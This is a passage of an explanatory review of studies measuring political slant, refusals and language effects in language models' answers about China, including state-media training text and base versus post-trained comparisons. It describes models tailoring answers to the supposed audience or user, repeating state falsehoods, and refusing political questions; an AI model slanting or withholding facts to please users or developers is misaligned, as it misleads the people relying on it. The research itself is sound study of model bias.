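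Many measures mix these categories. China Media Project's *China's global AI firewall* (2025) reports that the website SpeechMap sorted answers to 50 China-sensitive questions into complete, evasive and denied. A "complete" answer could still consist entirely of government talking points. The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models* describes an audit by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources. In the audit, five Chinese models repeated or failed to correct false claims from state-affiliated media 60 percent of the time. A model can fail to correct a claim by declining to discuss it, so that figure may include refusals.

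### Refusals and errors in nine models

Pan and Xu (2026) measured refusals and errors separately in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. (Xu here is Xu Xu, not the Yiqing Xu who studied Chinese ideology with Pan.) They asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models were BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Baidu's Ernie Bot from 2023, and DeepSeek from 2025. The other five were versions of GPT and Llama.

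The questions covered events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually before it blocked the whole Chinese-language edition in 2015. Nearly every model answered each question in 100 separate conversations.

When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of them, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No other model refused more than 2.8 percent.

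The models differed less in accuracy. Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it missed the key facts, such as that *1984* is a novel by George Orwell. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22 percent of the time, compared with about 8 percent for BaiChuan and ChatGLM and 6 to 10 percent for the GPT models. BaiChuan's figure may be low partly because it attempted so few answers. Small differences between models mean little, because the automatic scoring agreed with human judgements only 83 percent of the time.

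Some inaccurate answers disputed the question's premise, some invented facts, as with Liu Xiaobo, and some left out the main point. For example, one model, asked about internet censorship, said that the government manages the internet according to law but didn't mention the system that blocks foreign websites.

### Training text or the developer's choice

Developers may not have intended these refusals. Decades of censorship have removed many subjects from Chinese text, and a model trained on that text may know little about them. Pan and Xu tested this explanation by asking the same questions in English. If gaps in Chinese text caused the refusals, the Chinese models should have refused much less often in English. They refused less often, but the drop was much smaller than the difference in refusal rates between Chinese and other models.

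Pan and Xu also analyzed 30 less sensitive questions separately, on subjects the Chinese government lets people discuss. The gap in refusals was much smaller on these, which counts against the idea that Chinese models are simply weaker or more cautious about everything. The smaller gap does less to rule out the effect of training text. Pan and Xu confirmed that a topic was less sensitive by finding information about it on Baidu, China's censored search engine, so Chinese text also covers these topics better.

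The English comparison makes it likely that developers' choices caused most of the refusals. Missing text also explains errors better than refusals, since a model trained on little text about a subject can still produce a false answer. Pan and Xu point out that ChatGLM, which refused least, was based on a version from before China's Interim Measures took effect. But this is one model, and its academic origins could also explain the difference. They stress that their study does not establish that regulation caused the refusals.

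Models developed outside China can also repeat falsehoods about it. Mendès France (2026), in *Europe, we have a problem*, found that the French model Mistral Medium denied that there were camps in Xinjiang in 69 of 70 answers in Chinese, but never in French or English. Possible sources of these denials include Chinese training text and outputs copied from other models.

Western models also refuse questions. *Model Audit*, a website that extends an earlier study of state media's influence to newer models, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5 percent of the site's prompts about various countries and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8 percent.

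### The Vals AI ranking

Vals AI, a company that tests models, published a broader comparison in October 2026. It asked models hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China in five languages and let them answer in their own words (Ozerov, 2026, *How pro-China are Chinese models?*). Some questions were about facts, and others were about opinions or how things ought to be.

Vals counts an answer as having a "pro-China lean" if it agrees with official positions and narratives, describes the Chinese government in terms positive from a Western liberal-democratic perspective, or sides with government authority on a question of principle. Scores run from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most), and mixed answers count as 0.

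This is the order of the 25 models in the main comparison, with 1 the most pro-China:

| Ranks | Chinese models | American models | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | DeepSeek R1 (1), Qwen3.8 Max (2), Hy4 Preview (3), Kimi K3 (4), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (5), GLM-5.3 (6) | None | None |
| 7–14 | Step 5 Preview (8), MiniMax M3 (9), Ling 3.1 Flash (11), MiMo V2.6 Pro (14) | Laguna S 2.1 (10), Nemotron 3.5 Lightning (12), Gemini 4 Argon (13) | Solar Pro 4, South Korea (7) |
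| 15–25 | None | Muse Wonder Full (16), Claude Opus 5.5 (18), Inkling (19), Claude Fable 5.1 (21), GPT-6 Luna (22), GPT-6.1 Sol (23), GPT-6 Astra (24), Grok 4.7 (25) | Mistral Large 4, France (15); Command A Plus, Canada (17); Kolibri-1, Germany (20) |

The ten Chinese and eleven American models form 110 pairs with one model from each country. The Chinese model ranks as more pro-China in 106 of them. If the developer's country made no difference, the expected number would be about 55.

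The Chinese models still vary widely, so Chinese rules do not produce uniform answers. MiMo, from the phone maker Xiaomi, ranks as less pro-China than Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Another Chinese model, GLM-5.3 Flash, answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights, and wrote that the United Nations and others had documented the violations extensively.

The definition of "pro-China lean" includes agreement on facts as well as judgements, so a model that confirms a true official claim counts as agreeing with an official position. The scale also takes Western liberal democracy as its reference point, so 0 is not necessarily neutral. A model that wrote like a typical Indian or Brazilian diplomat might score above 0 even if no Chinese developer had trained it.

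### How much depends on counting refusals

Most recent Chinese models in the Vals test rarely refused. They often endorsed official positions instead, although DeepSeek's latest model refused many political questions. Vals lets readers of its results count a refusal as 0 or +1, or leave it out. Suppose a model refuses a share $r$ of the questions and averages $m$ on the rest. Its score is then

$$(1-r)m, \qquad (1-r)m + r, \qquad \text{or} \qquad m$$

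respectively. With invented values of $r = 0.6$ and $m = 0.2$, the three scores are 0.08, 0.68 and 0.2. The same model could look almost neutral or strongly pro-China. Leaving refusals out is the best choice for comparing judgements, but the remaining questions may be the ones on which the model has least to hide.

The German company Aleph Alpha published a similar test in September 2026. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports that the test used 967 questions on subjects such as Tiananmen, Taiwan and internet censorship. A scoring system sorted the answers into balanced explanations, official positions, evasions and refusals. Six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers to 17 to 41 percent of the questions, compared with 70 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 92 percent for Mistral Small.

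DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two thirds of the questions and gave balanced answers to at least 17 percent, so at most about 16 percent of its answers could have been evasive or repeated official positions. A model can therefore score low for balance mainly because it refuses to answer, rather than because it usually argues for the government.

Aleph Alpha sells AI to governments and companies that want to avoid depending on foreign suppliers, which gives it a commercial interest in making Chinese models look bad. However, its methods and sample answers are public, and Vals AI also found that DeepSeek refused frequently.

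Aleph Alpha also found official Chinese positions in 17 percent of the answers from Nvidia's Nemotron Cascade 2. Aleph Alpha suspects the training data, in which DeepSeek and Qwen models had generated about 3,500 of 9.3 million records (about 0.04 percent). If that is the cause, a few examples had a surprisingly large effect. Still, an American model can acquire a Chinese slant without its developer choosing it.

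### The audience and the task

Vals AI found that the models' answers about China depend partly on the supposed audience. In one experiment, it added an instruction saying that a company in a particular country was using the model internally. Placing the company in the United States generally made Chinese models less pro-China. Some models gave answers more favourable to China when the company was in mainland China than when it was in the United States. The models, especially the Chinese ones, also leaned more towards China when questioned in Chinese.

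A model that changes its answer depending on the audience may be predicting what that audience expects. The answer is still an elicited value, but it is weaker evidence of a general preference than an answer that stays the same for every audience.

Results also depend on the task. Forcing the models to answer yes or no sometimes changed the results substantially, and made them reason more often about which answer was expected. Vals also put Chinese models into agent software, which lets a model carry out tasks such as coding over many steps. This typically reduced refusals, endorsements of official positions and the overall lean. This may be because developers teach the approved answers mainly in ordinary conversations, so the training has less effect elsewhere.

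Political positions can also appear in tasks where nobody asked for an opinion. On some tasks, certain models, including OpenAI's latest image model, used official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan is part of China. The developer's country therefore does not fully predict this behavior either.

### Disputes that do not involve China

If Chinese models were trained to favour state authority in general, they should also differ from American models on questions about other countries. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 political issues, including five about China's conduct. They asked each question in three wordings and took the majority answer.

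DeepSeek, the only Chinese model in the study, took the Chinese government's side on all five questions about China. It was the only model to answer that China respects minority rights, is not violating human rights in Xinjiang and has a justified position in the South China Sea. Mistral and Gemini also supported China's rule over Tibet, and Mistral also supported its construction of artificial islands.

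On the other 19 issues, DeepSeek gave nearly the same answers as GPT-5:

| Model | Same answer as GPT-5 on the 5 China issues | Same answer as GPT-5 on the other 19 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4 | 18 |
| **DeepSeek** | **0** | **18** |
| Grok-3-mini | 5 | 17 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5 | 17 |
| Mistral 7B | 3 | 14 |

The one exception was a dispute between Japan and Russia over the Kuril Islands, where DeepSeek sided with Russia, though not in every wording of the question. DeepSeek sided with Ukraine in its war with Russia. It also answered that promoting democracy is good foreign policy, and that other countries may intervene to protect human rights. The last two answers conflict with Beijing's principle of non-interference, so they are hard to explain as official positions.

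Some of the 19 questions were easy, such as whether women should have the same rights as men, and the study included only one Chinese model. But the contrast between 0 of 5 and 18 of 19 is large, and it fits the view that DeepSeek shares most of its judgements with American models but makes exceptions for China. Some of these exceptions are firm. Alali and colleagues could not change DeepSeek's position on Tibet, the South China Sea or the artificial islands by presenting arguments, rewording the question or changing the language.

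### Ratings of leaders and countries

Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025), in *Do language models favor their home countries?*, asked DeepSeek, GPT-4o, Grok and Mistral to rate world leaders and countries from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable). The ratings of leaders covered the economy, international relations, human rights and the environment.

DeepSeek favoured China more than the other three models did, but it did not favour China over other countries. It rated Xi Jinping significantly higher than the other models did and was the only one to rate him favourably overall, although it rated him slightly below neutral on human rights. It consistently rated France's President Macron above Xi. When questioned in English, it gave its highest country ratings to Taiwan and Japan and, like the other models, its lowest to Russia and China.

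One would expect this pattern if the models' views came mainly from the same English text and DeepSeek then received extra training about China. If training had given DeepSeek the Chinese government's general outlook, it would probably not rate Taiwan above China.

DeepSeek's written reasoning suggests that caution affected some of its ratings. Before rating Xi, it wrote that it had to be "extremely careful" and avoid comment on his domestic policies. It then declared resolute support for his leadership in its final answer. Such a rating may reflect a rule about how to discuss Xi more than a comparison of his record with Macron's.

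Judgements can also affect which falsehoods a model accepts. Chang and colleagues told DeepSeek and GPT-4o how favourably to regard each leader, then asked whether they agreed with false statements, such as the claim that Vladimir Putin had knelt before Xi in Moscow. The more favourable the assigned attitude, the more both models agreed with flattering falsehoods. The effect on hostile falsehoods was less consistent, and DeepSeek's agreement with those about Xi hardly changed. The experiment assigned these attitudes and did not measure the models' own.

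### Chinese slogans in answers about other countries

Training on China-sensitive questions can affect answers about other countries. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Slovak research institute CEIAS, describes a test that asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries and about Taiwan. The topics ranged from food and geography to human rights and political opposition.

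Claude scored how much each answer replaced the subject of the question with material about China. Of the 5,760 English answers about the 36 countries, 551 (just under 10 percent) contained substantial material about China, and about two thirds of those barely discussed the country in question. For example, when asked how Australia viewed the international order, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 began with Australia and then praised China's development under the Communist Party.

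Whether a model inserted Chinese messages into its answers depended much more on the topic than on the country. Kimi inserted them into about a third of its answers on sensitive topics and DeepSeek V3.2 into about a quarter, whether or not the country was friendly to China. Neither did so on questions about food or geography, except when they concerned Taiwan. Qwen 3.5 and GLM-5 inserted Chinese messages much less often, but did so frequently when asked about a country's policy on Taiwan.

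Slogans about China do appear in answers about other countries, but this is poor evidence of a general attitude towards authority or rights. For example, a slogan about China in an answer about Australia is not a judgement about Australia. The most likely explanation is that training taught the models to link certain topics with approved phrases, and that they also make this link when asked about other countries. One of the recurring phrases was "non-interference in internal affairs", yet the DeepSeek model that Alali and colleagues tested supported intervention to protect human rights. The versions may differ, but the phrase does not seem to express a principle that DeepSeek applies consistently.

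CEIAS accessed the models through OpenRouter, where some providers may add their own instructions, and asked each question only once in each language. It did not test American models, so there is no baseline for how often they insert an American viewpoint.

Aleph Alpha's results also suggest a limited spread. According to Jarvis AI, the Chinese models mostly gave balanced answers to general questions unrelated to China. But when asked about censorship in the United States, Qwen 3.6 began with a fairly balanced account and ended by defending China's management of the internet. This defence was a judgement about a general issue as well as China's reputation.

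The two groups appear similar on more abstract questions. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* reports preliminary scores from early 2026 for endorsing democracy, with six Chinese models scoring between 96 and 100 out of 100 and six models from large American developers scoring between 88 and 100. Since nearly all the models are close to the maximum, the test could easily miss smaller differences. It also does not show whether a model that endorses democracy in principle would do so when asked about China.

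### American models' national leanings

American models have leanings too, which researchers can easily miss if they treat American answers as neutral. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) asked two American and two Chinese models for help with writing tasks, such as a letter to a boss or the plot of a novel, on 60 political issues. They took 30 issues about China from American news and 30 about the United States from Chinese news. Combining these with 100 task templates, three framings and two languages gave 36,000 prompts per model.

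Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each text was favourable, neutral or unfavourable towards the issue. These are the shares of favourable texts minus the shares of unfavourable ones when the prompts were in English:

| Model | Developer's country | Issues about the United States | Issues about China |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | United States | +11.6 points | −22.2 points |
| Llama 3.3 | United States | +3.1 | −27.8 |
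| DeepSeek-V3 | China | −5.5 | −18.0 |
| Qwen 3 | China | −5.8 | −14.3 |

The American models were more favourable about American issues and more critical about Chinese ones than the Chinese models were. The two groups differed by an average of about 13 points on American issues and 9 on Chinese issues, and the difference was larger when the prompts were in Chinese. Refusals explain almost none of the difference, since no model refused more than 1.7 percent of the English prompts.

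The two columns are not comparable, because the issues came from different countries' news and some naturally invite more criticism. The study shows that the two groups of models lean differently, but it cannot establish which models are closer to a fair view. Because the judge, Gemini, is an American model, its labels could reflect a particular standard of neutrality, although they agreed well with those of human reviewers in both languages.

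Answers differed most by developer's country on subjects such as the Uyghurs, Tibet and Chinese cyber-espionage. But the Chinese models were also more critical of American influence in Latin America and of the American role in the war in Ukraine. This qualifies Alali and colleagues' finding that DeepSeek and the American models mostly agreed about foreign disputes, since models can agree that Ukraine is in the right and still write differently about what the United States is doing there.

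American models' leanings do not amount to loyalty to the American government. All nine models in Alali and colleagues' study described American foreign policy as imperialist, and GPT-4o and Grok rated President Trump unfavourably in March 2025. A likely source of the leanings is the English-language press, which often criticises American governments but is usually more critical of China's. Chinese models have learned from much of the same writing, which would explain why even DeepSeek and Qwen were more critical than favourable when they wrote about Chinese issues in English.

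## The same model asked in English and in Chinese

Asking one model the same question in English and in Chinese keeps the developer, the weights and the post-training the same, whereas all three can differ in comparisons between companies. The main change is which training text the model draws on, because the two languages share few tokens and an answer in Chinese depends more on what the model learned from Chinese text. If an American model becomes more favourable to Beijing when the question is in Chinese, a Chinese developer's decisions cannot be the direct cause.

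The comparison also separates the effect of language from that of the developer's region, two effects that *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* describes as hard to disentangle. One weakness is that developers do not post-train equally in every language, so a model could have learned a rule about Taiwan mainly from Chinese conversations.

### State media in the training text

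The most thorough work on this question is *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, May 2026). It combines six studies, none decisive alone, to argue that governments influence even models they do not regulate, because they control much of the writing that developers collect for training.

The first study searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset made from Common Crawl, for state-coordinated media, meaning news that the Chinese state scripts or selects. The researchers looked for five-word sequences that overlapped with about 530,000 newspaper articles they had traced to government scripts and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. Two reviewers checked pairs of texts just above the match threshold and judged that 86 and 95 percent of them contained copied text.

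About 3.1 million of the Chinese documents, or 1.64 percent, matched. Among documents that mentioned Chinese leaders or political institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3 to 24 percent, depending on the keyword. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of this text.

Waight and colleagues report that the matches outnumber documents from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1. That comparison is uneven because it counts state text wherever someone has copied it but Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site. When they searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio fell to 12 to 1.

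The makers of GPT and Claude do not publish their training text, so the researchers in the second study tested what the models had memorised. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and checked whether it produced nearly the same ending. Five GPT and Claude models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the state-media phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases. The models were therefore almost certainly trained on text containing this language, though possibly in foreign reports that quoted it.

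The companies had retired most of the models in the paper by the time it came out, so the team repeated the main tests on current models, as it explains in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*. The new results in *Memorization Evidence* show higher memorisation rates for newer and larger models. Some of the increase may come from a change in the test, because the team instructed only the new models to continue the text without commentary.

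### Training a model further on state media

The third study tested whether such text changes a model's answers. Waight and colleagues started with Meta's Llama 2 13B, which had been trained on very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on one of three collections: news scripted by the state, other news from state-controlled media on similar topics and dates, or ordinary Chinese web pages. They then gave every version the same English post-training and asked it 144 questions about Chinese politics. They used GPT-4o to compare each answer with one from a version without the extra Chinese text.

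After 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer to questions in Chinese almost 80 percent of the time. All three collections made answers more favourable, but the scripted news had the largest effect. When asked "Is China an autocracy?" after 64,000 articles, the model trained on scripted news answered that China was a democracy, not an autocracy, while the one trained on ordinary web pages still answered that China was autocratic.

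This comparison is the strongest causal evidence in the paper, because the versions differed only in the added text. It also supports the idea that language determines which text a model draws on. The effect was strongest in Chinese, but it spread to Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, which share some tokens with Chinese. English answers also changed.

The experiment probably exaggerates the effect in ordinary training, because recently seen text influences models more strongly, and the experiment added the state media last. A win rate measures how often an answer is more favourable, not by how much. Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, but nobody outside the companies that make the leading commercial models can run it on them.

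### Commercial models in two languages

In the fourth study, the researchers put the same political questions to commercial models in Chinese and in English. They translated each answer into the other language, so that judges could compare the pair in one language without knowing which answer was originally Chinese. Nine research assistants judged answers from GPT-3.5. For questions about China, they found the originally Chinese answer more favourable 75.3 percent of the time. For other questions, the figure was 52.8 percent, close to chance.

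A larger version used 828 questions about six countries, with language models as judges. The answer to the Chinese prompt was more favourable to China in these shares of comparisons:

| Model | Chinese-prompt answer more favourable | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% | 0.79 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 1.66 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% | 2.01 |

The larger model from each company showed the larger gap between its English and Chinese answers. If models converged on one view regardless of language as they became more capable, the gap should have narrowed. Larger models may instead be better at reproducing what people write in each language.

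Answers to Chinese prompts were also often more favourable to Russia and North Korea, but showed no clear pattern for English-speaking countries. So the models were not simply more favourable to every government when prompted in Chinese.

The fifth study repeated the test with real people's questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, taken from ChatGPT conversations and two Chinese question-and-answer sites, and found the same result. The researchers also examined Chinese speakers' political requests to ChatGPT. They found that 30 percent sought information or opinions and half were for text such as school essays or work documents, so a slant could reach other readers as well as the user.

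*Model Audit* reports that in the rerun, all nine current models gave answers more favourable to China when asked in Chinese. The nine were Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions each of GPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The gap was small for DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose Chinese answer was the more favourable one only 59 percent of the time. Its English answers already used the official phrase "whole-process people's democracy" to describe China's political system, so there was little room for its Chinese answers to be more favourable.

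### Press freedom in 37 countries

If state control of the media causes the language gap, the gap should appear in other countries with controlled media. In the sixth study, Waight and colleagues tested this in 37 countries, including Turkmenistan, Vietnam, Poland and Denmark. Each country is home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its official language. They asked roughly 134 questions per country in English and in the local language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index.

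In countries with a less free press, answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the government than answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, the local language made little difference or made the answers more critical. The pattern did not appear when the researchers asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so it was not caused by some languages sounding more positive. The pattern also mostly held when they compared the local language with Spanish or Chinese instead of English.

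The team's rerun on current models found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers in the local language. The rerun included China as a 38th country, although *Cross-National Audit* treats China as a reference point because China's figure comes from the separate Chinese-English test. In a linear fit, press freedom accounts for about 79 percent of the variation between countries.

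Countries that differ in press freedom, such as Turkmenistan and Denmark, also differ in wealth and in how much text they put online, and a model may write more formally in a language it knows poorly. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6 percent of these questions and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5 percent. The rerun leaves out refused questions, so DeepSeek's results cover a narrower selection. The Chinese training experiment makes it plausible that state media plays a causal role, but nobody has repeated the experiment for the other countries.

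### Sixty issues and four models

Lim and Röttger also gave their writing tasks on 60 political issues in Chinese. In English, all four models had been more critical than favourable about Chinese issues, but in Chinese three of the four were more favourable than critical. The figures here, calculated from the paper's results, are again favourable minus unfavourable shares, in percentage points:

| Model | China issues, in Chinese | Change from English | US issues, in Chinese | Change from English |
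|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +13.4 | +35.6 | +19.0 | +7.4 |
| Llama 3.3 | −10.6 | +17.2 | +8.0 | +4.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +23.2 | +41.2 | −13.6 | −8.1 |
| Qwen 3 | +28.2 | +42.5 | −16.1 | −10.3 |

GPT-4o-mini was much more favourable about Chinese issues when writing in Chinese than DeepSeek-V3 or Qwen 3 were when writing in English. For example, its texts on Xi Jinping's approach to governance were mostly neutral in English but most often supportive in Chinese.

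On Chinese issues, changing the language moved a model by 34 points on average, while the average gap between American and Chinese models was 17. On American issues, language moved a model by about 8 points in either direction, less than the 21-point gap between the two countries' models. The gap between the countries' models was wider when they were asked in Chinese, perhaps because Chinese developers use more Chinese text or teach official positions mainly in Chinese.

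Lim and Röttger compared the full distributions of answers with a measure called Jensen-Shannon divergence. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the shares of answers in each category, from entirely favourable to entirely unfavourable, plus refusals. With $M$ as their average,

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log\frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

The result is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. Across all 60 issues, it averaged 0.0663 between languages and 0.0559 between American and Chinese models. Language therefore mattered more overall than the model's country of origin, by a small but statistically significant margin.

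The effects varied by issue. Language mattered most for China's handling of COVID-19 and its drive for technological self-reliance, while the developer's country mattered more for American economic policy and American influence in Latin America. Lim and Röttger stress that their results on developers are descriptive, because models from different countries also differ in many undisclosed aspects of their training.

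### Moral dilemmas in Mandarin

The language effect is much weaker on general moral questions. Haslett and colleagues found that prompting in Chinese only slightly reduced the models' resemblance to Americans on moral surveys. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (Powdthavee, 2026) used dilemmas instead. Six models rated how acceptable actions were, from 1 to 5, in nine languages. Some dilemmas concerned institutions, such as paying an official informally to get a permit, while others were personal, such as deceiving a friend.

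Powdthavee compared DeepSeek, the only Chinese model, with Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini and Grok. These are the average ratings from the first of two studies, where a lower number means stricter:

| Dilemmas | DeepSeek | Four American models |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional, in Mandarin | 2.36 | 2.84 |
| Institutional, in English | 2.71 | 2.94 |
| Personal, in Mandarin | 2.12 | 1.79 |

In the first study, DeepSeek was stricter than the American model about institutional dilemmas, especially in Mandarin, but more lenient about personal ones. The second study, with new dilemmas, confirmed only the result for institutional dilemmas. If one Mandarin rating of these dilemmas were drawn at random from each model, the American model's would be higher about 16 percentage points more often than it would be lower. The models did not clearly differ on personal dilemmas, so DeepSeek's leniency in the first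 study may have depended on the dilemmas or model version used there.

Powdthavee attributes the strictness to political moderation, since the dilemmas touched on corruption, civil disobedience and whistleblowing. This explanation fits civil disobedience better than bribery, which a model can condemn without any political training. Chinese official writing also condemns corruption at length, so DeepSeek could have learned the judgement from ordinary text. The strictness is some evidence against complete convergence, because it is a real difference on moral questions that mostly do not mention China. But the difference is modest and comes from one Chinese model and 30 short dilemmas that each model rated many times.

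Language had very little effect on the ratings overall. In the first study, it accounted for less than 0.2 percent of their variation. In the second, ratings in Danish and Chinese were nearly the same, even though Denmark and China differed more than any other pair on a combined measure of corruption, rule of law and press freedom.

Convergent formation predicts this stability, but so does a simpler account in which models learn moral judgements mainly from English text and English post-training, then apply them in every language. The stability is therefore weak evidence for convergent formation. Answers about Chinese politics change more because there is a lot of Chinese text about the Party and it differs sharply from English text on the subject.

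### Guessing who is asking

A model could also change its answer because the language is evidence of who the user is. Someone who writes in simplified Chinese characters probably lives in mainland China, and may be more likely to approve of its government than someone who writes in English. Post-training rewards answers that people like, which can teach a model to agree with its user. The model would then be adapting its answer to the likely user, even if it could give either answer equally well in both languages.

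The Vals AI test provides some evidence for this, since some models changed their answers depending on the stated country of the user's company as well as the prompt language. Haslett and colleagues' Chinese persona is a less direct test, because they told the model who to be rather than who was asking.

The idea that models guess what users want to hear does not easily explain all of Waight and colleagues' results. In countries with a free press, models were no more favourable to the country in its own language, though a model that flattered its users' national pride should favour Denmark more in Danish. After training on Chinese state media, Llama also became more favourable to Beijing in Japanese, which there is little reason to think a Japanese user would want. Both results fit better with an effect of the training text. Models were also more favourable to Russia in Chinese, which fits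 both explanations, since Chinese media are friendly to Russia and a model might expect Chinese readers to be as well.

Researchers could separate the explanations by varying the language and the user's stated location independently, for example by asking in Chinese for a user in Singapore and in English for a user in Beijing. Guessing would be the better explanation if the answers changed with the stated location, and the training text would be the better one if they changed with the language. Language-specific post-training could also make the answers change with the language.

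### Language compared with developer

Pan and Xu found that refusals differed much more between Chinese and other developers than between languages, but for the slant of an answer, the two effects can be similar in size. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine small models that can interpret pictures, seven of them Chinese. It asked them about politically sensitive images and subjects, and counted answers that advanced the Chinese government's account, such as describing detention camps in Xinjiang as vocational training centres.

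Prompting in Chinese roughly tripled the odds of such an answer, and the effect appeared in every model. Chinese models gave these answers between 1.6 and 3.2 times as often as the other two, depending on which language model judged the answers. Yang and colleagues found that the prompt language had about the same effect on the odds regardless of the developer's country. In Lim and Röttger's writing tasks, however, it changed the Chinese models' responses more than those of other models.

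DeepSeek's strongest models are an exception, because the developer affects their answers far more than the language does. When both models were asked in Chinese, DeepSeek-R1's answer was more favourable to China than GPT-4o's for 99 percent of Waight and colleagues' questions. In log-odds, that is a difference of 4.6, while switching languages changed GPT-4o's answers by 1.66.

The rerun makes a similar comparison for newer models. *Cross-Model Audit* treats each of the nine models as two competitors, one answering in English and one in Chinese. Judges compare answers from different models in the same language, and from the same model in both languages. A Bradley-Terry ranking then places all 18 competitors on one scale, which separate rankings for each language could not do.

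DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked as the most favourable to China in both languages, at about 40 times the odds of the average model. That is 3.7 in log-odds, about ten times the 0.36 for its 59 percent language gap. The ratio is approximate because different judges produced the two figures. The ranking also omits any question a model refused to answer, and V4 Pro refused more than a fifth of the questions.

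A small language gap can therefore mean either that a model has no slant or that it has a strong one in both languages. Chinese web text alone does not easily explain V4 Pro's English answers, since GPT and Claude also learned from such text and are much less favourable to China in English. DeepSeek's own choices are a more likely cause, but the comparison does not show at which stage of training they mattered. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) attributes geopolitical bias mainly to post-training, though it found no statistically significant difference between the effects of Chinese prompts on post-trained models and on base models.

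## Models before and after post-training

Developers of open models often publish both the base model and the post-trained model, so researchers can ask both the same questions and see how much the answers changed. The two most direct comparisons suggest that post-training brought Chinese and American models closer together on American politics, but moved at least one Chinese model well away from the others on China. However, base models are bad at answering questions, so a neutral score from one may be weak evidence that it is neutral.

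### Seven pairs of models judging disputes between countries

Bladon and Bent, in *It's the humans, not the data* (2026), compared seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion weights each. Four pairs came from Chinese developers: Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Baichuan 2, Zhipu's GLM 4 and 01.AI's Yi 1.5. The others were Meta's Llama 3, Google's Gemma 4 and the French Mistral 7B.

The models judged short invented disputes between two countries. In one, a military aircraft from country A enters country B's airspace, and B shoots it down, killing the crew. A blames a navigation error and B calls the incursion deliberate. The researchers wrote 79 such scenarios and filled in the names of eight countries, which form 28 pairs. The country named first was the aggressor in some versions and the defender in others.

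For every scenario, each model answered which country acted more justifiably and which acted less justifiably. A model that favours China should name China first and the other country second. If it names China both times, it is probably reacting to the word or its position. Bladon and Bent therefore used only the 31 of 79 scenarios in which the two answers named different countries for at least 70 percent of model-language combinations. Using a looser version of this coherence filter, which kept 75 scenarios, did not change the direction of any effect.

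The researchers did not simply record which letter a model chose. They read the probabilities it gave to "A" and "B" as the next token, asked again with the countries swapped, and averaged the log-odds for China:

$$F = \frac{1}{2}\left[\left(\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\right)_{\text{China is A}} + \left(\log\frac{P(B)}{P(A)}\right)_{\text{China is B}}\right]$$

Suppose a model's habit of answering "A" is worth 2 in log-odds and its preference for China is worth 0.5. The first term is then 2.5 and the second is −1.5. Their average is 0.5, so the habit cancels out and the preference remains. A score of 0 is neutral, and +3 means odds of about 20 to 1 in China's favour.

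### Which way the models moved

These are the scores in English, and positive numbers are in China's favour. The ranges for Llama and Gemma are calculated from the paper's other figures.

| Model | Developer's country | Base | Post-trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | China | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 | China | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 | China | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
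| Yi 1.5 | China | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |
| Llama 3 | United States | −0.2 to −0.3 | −0.96 | −0.7 to −0.8 |
| Gemma 4 | United States | −0.2 to −0.3 | −1.01 | −0.7 to −0.8 |
| Mistral 7B | France | −0.73 | −2.77 | −2.04 |

Qwen's base model gave China odds of 0.86 to 1, slightly worse than even, and the post-trained model gave it odds of 18 to 1. The odds rose by a factor of $e^{3.06}$, or about 21. The paper's summary calls this an 18-fold shift, but 18 to 1 is the odds after post-training.

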